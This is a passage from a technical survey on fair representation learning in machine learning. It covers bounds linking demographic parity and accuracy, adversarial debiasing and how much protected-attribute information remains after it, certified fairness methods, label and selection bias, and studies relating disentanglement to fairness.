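If the representation leaks 5 points, the minimum is 0.10, and at 10 points it is zero. The inequality also gives a minimum for the leakage. If a supposedly debiased classifier has error rates that sum to only 0.12 in this example, its representation leaks at least 4 points, even if the attackers tried so far have found less.

The proof does not depend on how the classifier was trained, so the bound applies whether an adversary removes the attribute from $z$, a disentangled task code is independent of it, or a constraint keeps the acceptance rates equal. For the coloured ones and sevens, the base rates differ by 90 percentage points, so the bound limits accuracy to 55%, the same limit as for an independent task code. Group DRO and feature swapping do not aim for equal acceptance rates on the original data, so they can avoid this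 limit.

Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, show where in a representation the accuracy loss arises. They separate the directions that help predict the label from those that help predict the attribute. If the two sets are at right angles, removing the attribute's directions does not reduce accuracy. If they overlap, a developer can restore the shared directions one at a time, and each one lowers the smallest achievable squared error or leaves it unchanged. Leaving out all the shared directions makes predictions independent of the attribute, but only if the remaining directions vary independently of the removed ones.

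Zhao and Gordon also prove that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of the label noise in both groups, the distance between their distributions of $z$, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. Fair representations remove the distance. But by the same triangle inequality, the sum is never smaller than the difference in base rates, so the bound cannot guarantee a smaller difference in error rates than that. On Adult, the error rates for men and women differed by 11.5 points under standard training and by 10.6 to 11.6 points under adversarial training.

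### Equalized odds and conditional alignment

Equalized odds does not rule out a perfect classifier, because it allows each group its own acceptance rate. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, use this by training against two adversaries. One adversary, $h_1$, predicts the attribute only for examples with a positive label, and the other, $h_0$, only for those with a negative label:

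$$\min_{f,g}\ \max_{h_0,h_1}\ B_y(f,g) - \lambda\big(B_a^0(f,h_0) + B_a^1(f,h_1)\big)$$

$B_y$ is the classifier's error rate on positive examples plus its error rate on negative ones. $B_a^0$ and $B_a^1$ are the adversaries' error rates, each summed over the two values of the attribute. In practice, training replaces these error rates with cross-entropy and gives rarer classes more weight.

The aim is *conditional alignment*: qualified people have the same distribution of $z$ in both groups, and so do unqualified people. Every decision layer on $z$ then has the same true and false positive rates in both groups. Group $a$'s acceptance rate is $b_a\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-b_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$, which gives

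$$\Delta_{DP} = |b_0 - b_1| \times |\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}|$$

If two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, a classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups has a gap in acceptance rates of 14 points. A perfect classifier has a gap of 20 points, so Zhao and Gordon's minimum error is zero. Under conditional alignment, the gap can never exceed the difference in base rates. The representation may still leak up to 10 points to an attacker that does not see the label.

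Under equalized odds, the groups' error rates differ by $|b_0-b_1| \times |\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}|$, where FNR is the false negative rate. The difference is only 2 points in the example, and it would be zero if FPR and FNR were equal. The balanced loss $B_y$ keeps both rates low, but it can raise total errors when one label is rare. At its strongest setting, the method nearly eliminated the difference in error rates between men and women on Adult, where a quarter of people have a high income, but it made more errors. The labels are more balanced in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which 47% reoffended within two years. Zhao and colleagues found that the method lost less accuracy on this dataset than the other debiasing methods they compared.

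### The frontier for imperfect classifiers

Equalized odds can still lower accuracy when the inputs do not determine the label. Suppose two equally large groups have base rates of 50% and 10%, and the only input is a test that is correct for 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives in each group. A classifier that follows the test satisfies equalized odds and has an error rate of 20% in both groups. A classifier that also used group membership could follow the test in the first group and reject everyone in the second, which would halve the second group's error rate to 10%. But it would violate equalized odds, because its true positive rate would be 80% in the first group and zero in the second.

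Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, generalises this trade-off, using the name *separation* for equalized odds. Xu measures a prediction's utility $u$ and its violation of separation $v$ in bits:

$$u = I(\hat y; y), \qquad v = I(\hat y; a \mid y)$$

The frontier is the highest utility possible at each level of violation. Xu proves that the best predictor with $v=0$ is no more informative than the best one that ignores the attribute, provided that the input is independent of the attribute once the true label is known and that every label found in one group occurs in all of them. Under these conditions, any predictor with higher utility must violate separation. In the test example, using the group raises utility from 0.24 to 0.28 bits and the violation from zero to 0.17 bits.

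The first condition rarely holds exactly in real data, as Xu acknowledges, because inputs encode the attribute redundantly. Another theorem, which does not depend on this condition, shows that the frontier is concave if a developer may choose at random between two predictors and reveal which one was used. Each equal reduction in violation then lowers utility by at least as much as the last. Xu found this pattern in the 45,000-record Bank dataset, where reducing the violation lowered utility little at first but much more near zero.

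For these experiments, Xu estimated $v$ from the groups' average predicted probabilities for each true label and added the estimate to the loss as a penalty. The estimate suits a system that makes each decision at random with the predicted probability. With a fixed threshold, decisions can still differ between groups when these averages are equal, as with the smoothed gap.

### If the labels themselves are biased

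All these bounds count an error whenever a prediction differs from the recorded label. Suppose that 50 people in each group of 100 are in fact qualified, but the data wrongly record 20 of those in the second group as unqualified. The recorded base rates are again 50% and 30%. If the classifier is perfect for the first group, its results depend on whom it accepts from the second:

| Accepted from the second group | Error rate against the labels | True error rate |
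|---|---|---|
| The 30 people recorded as qualified | 0 | 0.20 |
| Those 30 and the 20 mislabelled people | 0.20 | 0 |
| Those 30 and 20 unqualified people | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The last two classifiers both have equal acceptance rates and reach Zhao and Gordon's minimum exactly. One makes every decision correctly, so its measured loss comes entirely from errors in the labels. The other makes twice as many true errors as the classifier that reproduces the biased labels. Equal acceptance rates help only if the trained classifier accepts the right people, which can happen when the mislabelled people resemble those recorded as qualified.

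Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated this situation with data modelled on COMPAS. They generated true labels that were independent of the protected attribute, added bias to them, and trained classifiers with varying pressure towards parity. Fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the true ones. The simulation assumes equal true base rates, and Wick and colleagues state that their conclusion may not apply where base rates differ.

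In another version of the objection, the accuracy cost comes from the inputs rather than the labels. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) considers equal opportunity when one group's features are noisier. In its example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam, while unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other, which wrongly reject 2.3% and 6.7% of their qualified members. Lowering the second mark to 2 equalises these rates but raises that group's error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%, if half its members are qualified. If its unqualified members also averaged 0, a mark of 2 would be the most accurate for that group too.

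Dutta and colleagues prove that such "ideal" distributions always exist in their setting, so a classifier that looks too lenient on the given data is optimal for some other data. These distributions are not unique, they note, so their existence does not show that the real world, measured without noise, would look like any of them. They also show that collecting another feature makes qualified and unqualified people easier to tell apart exactly when that feature contains information about the label that the existing features lack. This can reduce the trade-off without any assumption about an ideal world.

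Some of these assumptions can be checked against data. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, assume that the true base rate $p$ is the same in both groups and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. Then, for each group,

$$1-\frac{P(y=0\mid a)}{\max_x P(y=0\mid x,a)}\ \le\ p\ \le\ \frac{P(y=1\mid a)}{\max_x P(y=1\mid x,a)}$$

The probabilities come from the recorded data. In one example, all men with doctorates have positive labels and all men with only a bachelor's degree have negative ones. The men's labels therefore cannot be wrong, and $p$ must equal their recorded base rate of 71%. Among women, 27% have positive labels overall, and the highest share is two thirds, among those with doctorates. At most a third of women's true positives can therefore have received the wrong label, which puts $p$ between 27% and 41%. No value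 of $p$ satisfies both conditions, so label bias of this kind cannot explain the data. A dataset that passes the test may still have correct labels and unequal base rates.

The objection is weaker when the labels are right but the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose two groups each have 50 people with good grades, 40 of them qualified, and 50 with poor grades, 10 of them qualified, so both have a true base rate of 50%. The training data omit half the qualified people in the second group, which lowers its recorded base rate to 33%. A model that predicts the true probabilities, 0.8 for good grades and 0.2 for poor ones, gives the people left in that group an average probability of 44%. The gap between the groups' average predictions is 6 points in the biased sample and zero in the full population, so a parity constraint applied to the sample would move training away from the correct model.

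Favier and colleagues prove that such a gap remains whenever selection under-represents qualified people in one group but not the other, unless the inputs carry no information about the label within the affected group. The coloured digits are an extreme case, where a perfect classifier that uses only shape has a gap of 90 points. One remedy is to measure parity on data that represent the population. Wick and colleagues do this with unlabelled examples, and report that their method can overcome selection bias in the training set when other fairness methods cannot.

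### Fairness for every later task

A data owner may want to publish a representation that others can use for any task without building unfair classifiers. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee this. For demographic parity, the proof starts from the fact that any classifier that does not give everyone the same decision accepts some people in one group and rejects some in the other. In a population of only these people, half from each group, the parity gap is 100 percentage points. A representation that permits even one such classifier therefore cannot guarantee parity for every population.

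Such a population is artificial, but designers face the same problem in practice because applicants differ between universities, courses and years. LAFTR's guarantee for every decision layer is consistent with this result because it holds for a fixed population whose data the designer has.

Equalized odds fails even if the population stays the same. Take two tasks, at least one with unequal base rates, and suppose that a representation allows a perfect classifier for each. If every classifier on the representation must satisfy equalized odds on both tasks, then so must each task's perfect classifier when someone applies it to the other task. Sort people into four cells by their two true labels:

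| | Positive on task 2 | Negative on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on task 1 | $n_{11}$ | $n_{10}$ |
| Negative on task 1 | $n_{01}$ | $n_{00}$ |

Equalized odds on task 1 requires the ratio $n_{11}:n_{10}$ to be the same in both groups, and also $n_{01}:n_{00}$. Task 2 adds the same requirement for $n_{11}:n_{01}$ and $n_{10}:n_{00}$. Together, these ratios fix the share of people in every cell, so the groups have equal base rates on both tasks, which contradicts the assumption. (The argument needs one exception that the paper does not state: the second task must not simply be the first with its labels reversed.)

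The result covers every possible classifier, including one that a malicious user designs to discriminate. It does not rule out fair classifiers from users who only want accuracy, because the perfect classifier for each task satisfies equalized odds on that task. *Fair Representation* (2021) proves that, even for unknown tasks, a representation can exactly satisfy seven group fairness criteria when base rates are equal and approximately satisfy them when base rates differ.

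### The distance between bounds and trained networks

None of these proofs predicts how much accuracy a particular network will lose. In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, the base rates differ by 19.7 points, so under parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.197. But their network's error rates already summed to 0.275 under standard training, so the theorem doesn't rule out that network reaching parity without additional errors.

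With an adversary of weight 5, the demographic parity gap fell from 18.9 points to 3.2, and the error rates summed to 0.295, compared with a theoretical lower bound of 0.165. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap by another 0.4 points but raised the sum to 0.360. The lower bound rose by only 0.004, so by this measure the parity requirement explains very little of the increase in error.

A more useful comparison would be with the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive it for any number of labels when the attribute is not an input. For demographic parity, it chooses the label $i$ with the highest score

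$$P(y=i\mid x) + \sum_a \lambda_{i,a}\left(1-\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(a)}\right)$$

The multipliers $\lambda_{i,a}$ depend on the permitted gap. The correction is zero for a person whose inputs carry no information about their group, so the optimal classifier infers people's groups from the other inputs to compensate for group membership. Deleting those inputs beforehand would prevent this. The formula also requires the true probabilities of the label and the group for every input. A developer can only estimate these from data, usually with another trained model, so the optimum is uncertain.

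## Tests with a new attacker on the finished representation

An adversary that performs at chance when training ends may have missed information about the protected attribute. The attacker test from the first section can reveal this because it trains a new attacker on a frozen encoder. If the attacker predicts the attribute better than the adversary did, the representation still contains information that the adversary missed.

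If most happy tweets in the attacker's data come from one group, the attacker can predict the group from sentiment alone, which any good sentiment classifier has to represent. Elazar and Goldberg therefore train and test their attackers on data in which each group has as many positive as negative examples.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg ran the test in 2018 on a small recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word. They removed emojis and user names from the tweets. One task was to predict whether the missing emojis were positive or negative, and another was whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The race labels came from a statistical model of users' locations and vocabulary, so they largely reflect dialect. Random guessing would be 50% accurate for every prediction.

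| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, standard → adversarial | Attacker's accuracy, standard → adversarial | Share of leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% | 16% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% | 22% |

In every case, the adversary's accuracy ended near 50%. For sentiment and race, the adversary ended at 49.0%, while the attacker reached 56.0% with the same architecture and training tweets. The attacker reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

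A decision layer's demographic parity gap can be twice the leakage, so the gap here could be as large as 19.4 points. Someone who trusted the adversary's 49.0% would have expected at most 2 points.

Elazar and Goldberg looked for the source of the leak and found that memorisation of the training tweets by the encoder and adversary could not fully explain it. Memorisation alone would have removed the attribute from those tweets and left it only in new ones, yet attackers trained and tested on different parts of the training data still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy. The researchers also combined parts of a leaky encoder with parts of one that leaked little. The attacker was 67.8% accurate with the leaky encoder's recurrent part and the other encoder's word vectors, compared with 59.3% for the opposite combination, so most of the leak came from how the network combined words. Rare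 words may also have contributed, because training updates their vectors less often, and the tweets that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which they disagreed.

### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce the leakage by strengthening the adversary. They tried more hidden units, a larger weight $\lambda$ on the reversed gradient, and several adversaries with different random starting weights. The table shows the leakage that remained in some of these runs, in points above guessing. The classifier's main task was predicting sentiment in the runs for race and predicting mentions in the runs for gender and age.

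| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, 300 units, $\lambda = 1$ | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, 8,000 units, $\lambda = 1$ | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| One, 300 units, $\lambda = 5$ | training failed | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Five, 300 units each, $\lambda = 1$ | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

No setting worked best in every case. The largest adversary reduced the gender leak but left slightly more information about age than no adversary. At $\lambda = 5$, the sentiment classifier was 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing, and at higher values training became extremely unstable. Five adversaries reduced all three leaks but lowered task accuracy by 3 to 5 points. With ten, the model could not learn the main task. Deeper adversaries and periodic resets of the adversary's weights brought no further improvement.

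Adversaries that differ only in their starting weights may all learn to detect the same features. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty to prevent this. Let the matrix $H_i$ contain the hidden-layer values of adversary $i$ for a batch of examples, with one row per example. The penalty is

$$\lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i\neq j} \big\|H_i^\top H_j\big\|_F^2$$

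where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is large when hidden units in different adversaries respond to the same examples, so it pushes the adversaries to use different evidence.

Sentiment and race were strongly correlated in the training tweets but balanced in the test tweets. One linear attacker predicted race from the final hidden layer, and another predicted it from the classifier's output score.

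| Method | Task accuracy | Difference in true positive rates | Attacker on representation | Attacker on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| INLP (linear erasure) | 68.5% | 25.1 points | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Diverse ensemble | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

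The adversarial methods removed nearly half of the leakage from the output but almost none from the representation. This is possible because the output uses only one combination of the coordinates of $z$, while an attacker on $z$ can use any combination. Part of the problem was that the network sat on top of DeepMoji, a model pretrained on over a billion tweets to predict emojis. DeepMoji's weights stayed fixed, and an attacker could predict race from its representation with 92.1% accuracy. Han and colleagues conclude that adversarial training must also update the pretrained model to have any chance of producing an unbiased representation.

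Linear erasure looks much better in this table than it should, because INLP removes the kind of information that a linear attacker uses. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on the same kind of data with a nonlinear attacker. This attacker predicted race with 86.7% accuracy after INLP and 87.9% after standard training.

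The advantage of diverse adversaries also shrank with better tuning. *FairLib* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) systematically searched the settings of each method. On tweets, the typical difference in true positive rates was 10.7 points with one adversary and 9.6 with diverse ones. On a second task, predicting professions from biographies, the differences were 9.3 and 9.4 points, respectively.

### Gender in photographs with balanced labels

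The output can leak the attribute even when the labels carry almost no information about it. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* tested this in 2019 with attackers that predicted a person's gender from an image model's output scores. In its balanced training sets, each activity or object appeared about equally often with men and with women.

For activities, balancing reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from the true labels from 68.3% to 54.0%. The accuracy of the attacker, which used the model's output, barely changed, from 76.9% to 74.8%. For objects, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 53.2% with the true labels and from 70.5% to 63.2% with the model's output. The attacker's accuracy probably fell less because nobody can balance features that have no label. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, the model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children also appear more often with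 women, so the score for cooking reveals something about gender.

An adversary on the last convolutional layer lowered the attacker's accuracy more than balancing the data did. On the original activity data, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 62.7%, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 40.1 to 37.9. Blacking out every person in the pictures lowered the attacker's accuracy almost as much, to 63.1%, but reduced F1 to 22.8. On the object data, the adversary lowered the attacker's accuracy to 64.9% and F1 by 1.2 points.

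Combining the adversary with balanced data reduced leakage further, to 57.5% for activities and 54.9% for objects. The F1 scores fell to 30.4 and 39.0, partly because balancing had discarded many training images. The attackers were fairly reliable, since changing their depth or training them on a quarter of the data moved their accuracy on the object model by less than 3 points.

### Output penalties can increase leakage

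A fairness penalty on the output lets the encoder keep information about the protected attribute. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that such a penalty usually makes the encoder represent the attribute more clearly. They trained image networks for 72 pairs of target and protected attributes from CelebA, such as smiling and youth, using a squared smoothed-gap penalty at twelve strengths. They then froze each network and trained a linear attacker on its last layer.

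In 71 of the 72 pairs, the attacker's accuracy tended to rise as the penalty got stronger, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the target was attractiveness and the protected attribute was sex, accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. This fits the formula in the previous section, in which the optimal fair classifier also infers people's groups.

Lohaus and colleagues also tested whether the decisions used this information. They trained a separate network with two outputs, $f$ for the target and $g$ for the protected attribute, and combined them:

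$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\, g(x) + a_2$$

With suitable constants, $F$ reproduced the penalised network's decisions on attractiveness about as closely as a retrained copy of that network did. For the fairest networks, replacing each person's $g(x)$ with the median value for the other sex changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% for retraining with a different random seed.

The evidence is indirect because the swap changes the reconstruction, not the penalised network. For smiling, where the penalty had narrowed the parity gap only from 15 to 10 points, the swap changed few decisions and the result was inconclusive. Where the effect is large, it has legal consequences, because US employment law forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex. Lohaus and colleagues argue that an equivalent adjustment inside a network is likely to be unlawful in many situations. They do not expect the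 same behaviour from methods that remove the attribute from the representation, but they did not test any.

### When leakage matters

Leakage may be harmless if the decision layer ignores it and nobody else uses the representation. The results of Shen and colleagues support the part about decisions. One of their methods deliberately adds race to the representation of a tweet. An attacker could then predict race perfectly, but the typical difference in true positive rates between groups was 9.9 points, compared with 38.8 under standard training. Another method mixes the groups' representations. On biographies, it reduced the attacker's accuracy from 98.0% to 76.3%, but the difference in true positive rates was 15.7 points, slightly more than the 14.9 under standard training.

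Across all their methods, the correlation between low leakage and fair predictions was 0.07 on tweets and −0.22 on biographies. These figures come from only eight methods with five runs each, so they cannot exclude a moderate relationship. They are also compatible with the proof that leakage limits the parity gap. After adversarial training on tweets, the attacker's accuracy was 78.8%, and at that accuracy the gap could be anywhere from zero to 58 points. The limit is useful only when leakage is close to zero.

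*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) similarly shows that a language model's associations between protected attributes and loaded words can be independent of how fairly the model performs.

Bias can return when a debiased encoder is reused with a new final layer. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained a language model to predict professions from biographies, using a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. They measured bias as the correlation between a profession's share of women and the model's advantage for women in that profession. The correlation was 0.76 with the original data and 0.32 with the balanced sample. When they then froze the encoder and retrained only the final layer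 on the original data, it rose back to 0.70.

How easily a probe could extract gender from the representation predicted bias better after this retraining than before. It explained 45% of the variation in the total difference in true positive rates, up from 5%. Eight of the nine bias measures for this task were more strongly related to the probe's success after retraining. Orgad and colleagues changed the training data rather than the objective, but the same risk applies to any method that leaves the attribute in $z$. Leakage therefore matters a great deal to a developer who publishes the encoder or expects to retrain the final layer, but little to one who keeps the whole model fixed and checks its decisions.

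### Certificates for every later classifier

Someone who publishes an encoder needs an upper limit on what any attacker could do, and a trained attacker gives only a lower one. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, obtain an upper limit by restricting the encoder. Theirs is a decision tree that sorts people into $k$ cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. The best attacker then simply guesses, in each cell, the group that lands there more often. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is

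$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\big(P(z_i\mid a=0),\ P(z_i\mid a=1)\big)$$

Suppose a representation has three cells, which contain 50%, 30% and 20% of one group and 40%, 30% and 30% of the other. The best attacker is right $\tfrac12(0.5+0.3+0.3) = 55\%$ of the time, so no classifier on this representation can have a demographic parity gap above 10 points.

In practice the shares come from a sample, so FARE replaces them with cautious estimates from confidence intervals. It computes these on data that did not train the tree and adds a margin for sampling error in the sum. The resulting limit holds with 95% probability for any data distribution and any type of classifier, provided the samples are independent and come from the population where people will use the representation.

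The certified limit can be well above the measured parity gap. On health insurance records, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had 79.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 26.2 points, while the certified limit was 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on that representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit. The most accurate FARE classifiers were up to 1.5 points less accurate than classifiers trained on the raw data.

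The loss was larger on some tasks that the tree had not been trained for. With the gap held to 20 points, FARE reached 74.4% on one medical condition, while the best uncertified method reached 78.3%. The certified limits for the five new tasks at that setting were between 48 and 73 points, too loose to offer much assurance. All the main experiments used tables of personal records, which suit decision trees better than images or text do.

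Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, keep a neural encoder and let the developer choose both the largest acceptable gap $\varepsilon$ and the probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. Their method, FRG, works as follows:

1. Train a variational autoencoder under a constraint on the estimated gap, enforced by a Lagrange multiplier.
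2. Freeze the encoder and train an attacker on its representations.
3. Run the attacker on held-out data and compute a confidence interval for its parity gap.
4. Release the encoder if the whole interval lies within $\pm\varepsilon$. Otherwise report that no solution was found.

The procedure does not try another encoder after a failure, because repeated tests on the same data would eventually let a bad one through.

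With $\delta = 0.1$, FRG stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs on three datasets and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. LAFTR and four other methods without such guarantees exceeded the limit more often when the later task was to predict the protected attribute. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than the gap the developer wanted. Among the methods that reliably met the limit, FRG tended to give the best predictions, especially for small $\varepsilon$. The minimum error that Zhao and Gordon proved still applies to both FRG and FARE.

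FRG's guarantee also assumes independent samples, enough data for a t-test and, most importantly, an optimal attacker. Luo and colleagues use a trained network in place of the optimal attacker, but such a network can miss information, as Elazar and Goldberg found with adversaries. If it does, the confidence interval is centred on an underestimate of the gap, and more data will narrow the interval without correcting the error. Luo and colleagues also considered known mathematical upper bounds that do not require an optimal attacker, but found them too loose to leave a useful representation.

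## Large samples of disentangled models on images with known factors

One disentangled encoder is weak evidence about fairness, because training with a different random seed may give a different result. Researchers have therefore trained thousands of encoders on images with known generating factors. In the dSprites dataset, for example, a program draws each picture from a chosen shape, size, orientation and position. Any factor can serve as the label and any other as the bias attribute. Researchers can measure how cleanly each encoder separates the factors and check whether classifiers built on the cleaner representations are fairer.

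Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, did this with 12,600 encoders from an earlier study. These covered six variants of the variational autoencoder, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. All the encoders had trained without labels. On top of them, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 90,000 classifiers, each on 10,000 labelled examples, and measured how far the predictions depended on each factor that was not the target:

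$$\text{unfairness} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} \mathrm{TV}\big(p(\hat y),\ p(\hat y\mid a=s)\big)$$

$S$ is the set of values the attribute can take, and TV is the total variation distance. For a yes-or-no label and two equally common groups, unfairness is half the demographic parity gap, so an unfairness of 20% corresponds to a gap of 40 percentage points.

### Unfairness without any correlation

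On five of the seven datasets, the worst encoders had an unfairness of 15% to 25%, averaged over their tasks. Many others did much better. The high values are surprising because label and attribute were independent in these images. All groups therefore had the same base rates, and a classifier without errors would have had an unfairness of zero. All the unfairness came from errors that affected the groups differently.

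Some such errors are unavoidable. Locatello and colleagues prove this with an example in which the label and the attribute $a$ are both coin flips, and the picture shows a mark if both are 1 and no mark otherwise. With a mark, the label is certainly 1. Without one, it is 1 with probability 1/3. The best possible predictions therefore average 2/3 in the group with $a=1$ and 1/3 in the other. No representation can fix this, because a picture without a mark doesn't show whether the label is 0 or 1.

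Disentanglement may help reduce avoidable errors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues compared unfairness with six measures of disentanglement. The DCI score, which is high when each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor, was the most closely related to fairness. The mutual information gap, which compares the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor, was second. Higher scores on five of the six measures were associated with lower unfairness on every dataset. The exception was Modularity, which, like DCI, measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor, but calculates this from mutual information.

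### Comparing encoders of equal accuracy

Disentangled representations also made the factors easier to predict, and more accurate classifiers tended to be fairer. The relation between disentanglement and fairness might therefore have been a by-product of accuracy. Few encoders have exactly the same accuracy, so Locatello and colleagues compared each with the five closest to it:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \frac15\sum_{i\in N}\text{score}_i$$

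Here $N$ contains the five encoders closest in accuracy to the one being adjusted. If an encoder has an unfairness of 8% and these neighbours average 10%, its adjusted unfairness is −2 percentage points. The same adjustment applies to the disentanglement scores.

The correlations became weaker but mostly remained. Four scores, including DCI and the mutual information gap, no longer correlated with fairness on SmallNORB, a dataset of toy photographs, and three no longer did on Shapes3D, which shows simple objects in a coloured room. Disentanglement thus seems to contribute to fairness beyond the effect of accuracy, though not on every dataset or by every measure. The evidence is also correlational, and Locatello and colleagues warn that a different collection of models could give different correlations.

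They tested whether accuracy could be used to choose a fair model without attribute labels. Among classifiers for the same task, the most accurate one was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. This method is much less safe when label and attribute are correlated. On the images of red 7s and green 1s, for example, a classifier can be 95% accurate by using only colour.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

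The encoders come from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). The paper also proves that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

Suppose an image depends on two independent factors, size $s$ and brightness $t$, each with a standard normal distribution. Define

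$$u = \frac{s+t}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s-t}{\sqrt2}$$

The new coordinates are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes both factors. A decoder that first computes $s$ and $t$ from $u$ and $v$ produces the same images with the same probabilities. The total correlation is zero in both cases, so neither the reconstruction loss nor an independence penalty favours the separated version. The theorem extends this to any distribution with a density and two or more independent coordinates, showing that all the coordinates can be mixed in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution.

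A developer without attribute labels therefore cannot tell from the training loss whether a single coordinate holds the attribute. If size is the bias attribute and the developer deletes $u$, the remaining coordinate still has a correlation of 0.71 with size, and the deletion also removes half of brightness's variance. Methods that avoid labels need some other assumption. Feature swapping, for instance, assumes that the bias is easier to learn than the task.

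The theorem does not exclude success in practice, because a network's architecture may happen to suit the data, but the experiments gave little reason to rely on this. The choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to select good models without labels. Even when the same score was used on both datasets, the settings that scored best on one beat a random choice on the other only 59.3% of the time.

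Using the same seven datasets, Locatello (2021) later found in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labels for about 0.01% to 0.5% of the data, even imprecise ones, were enough to train and identify disentangled models.

### Encoders trained on correlated factors

Independent factors are convenient for an experiment but rare in data that need debiasing. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on images in which they had deliberately correlated two factors. The probability of drawing the values $c_1$ and $c_2$ together was proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d = c_1 - \alpha c_2$ measures how far the pair lies from the line $c_1 = \alpha c_2$, and $\alpha$ puts the two factors on the same scale. A smaller $\sigma$ keeps the pairs closer to the line, which strengthens the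 correlation.

In theory, correlation between factors should favor entangled models. For example, a model with separate, independent coordinates for foot length and height would generate tall people with tiny feet as readily as tall people with large feet. The training data contain few tall people with tiny feet, so this model fits the data worse than one that mixes the two factors. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under an independent prior, a model can match correlated data perfectly only if its representation is entangled. Correlation therefore gives entangled models an advantage, whereas in the earlier theorem entangled and disentangled models could fit the data equally well.

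The encoders behaved accordingly. On Shapes3D, one coordinate typically followed the line along which object size and viewing angle varied together, and another captured deviations from it. The table gives the average entanglement of the correlated pair, with higher values meaning that the two factors are harder to separate:

| Correlated pair | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.4$ | $\sigma=0.7$ | No correlation |
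|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and modest on the other two datasets. Unfairness between the correlated factors rose with the strength of the correlation. Standard disentanglement scores, calculated over all factors, did not reveal the problem, because a model can still separate every other pair well.

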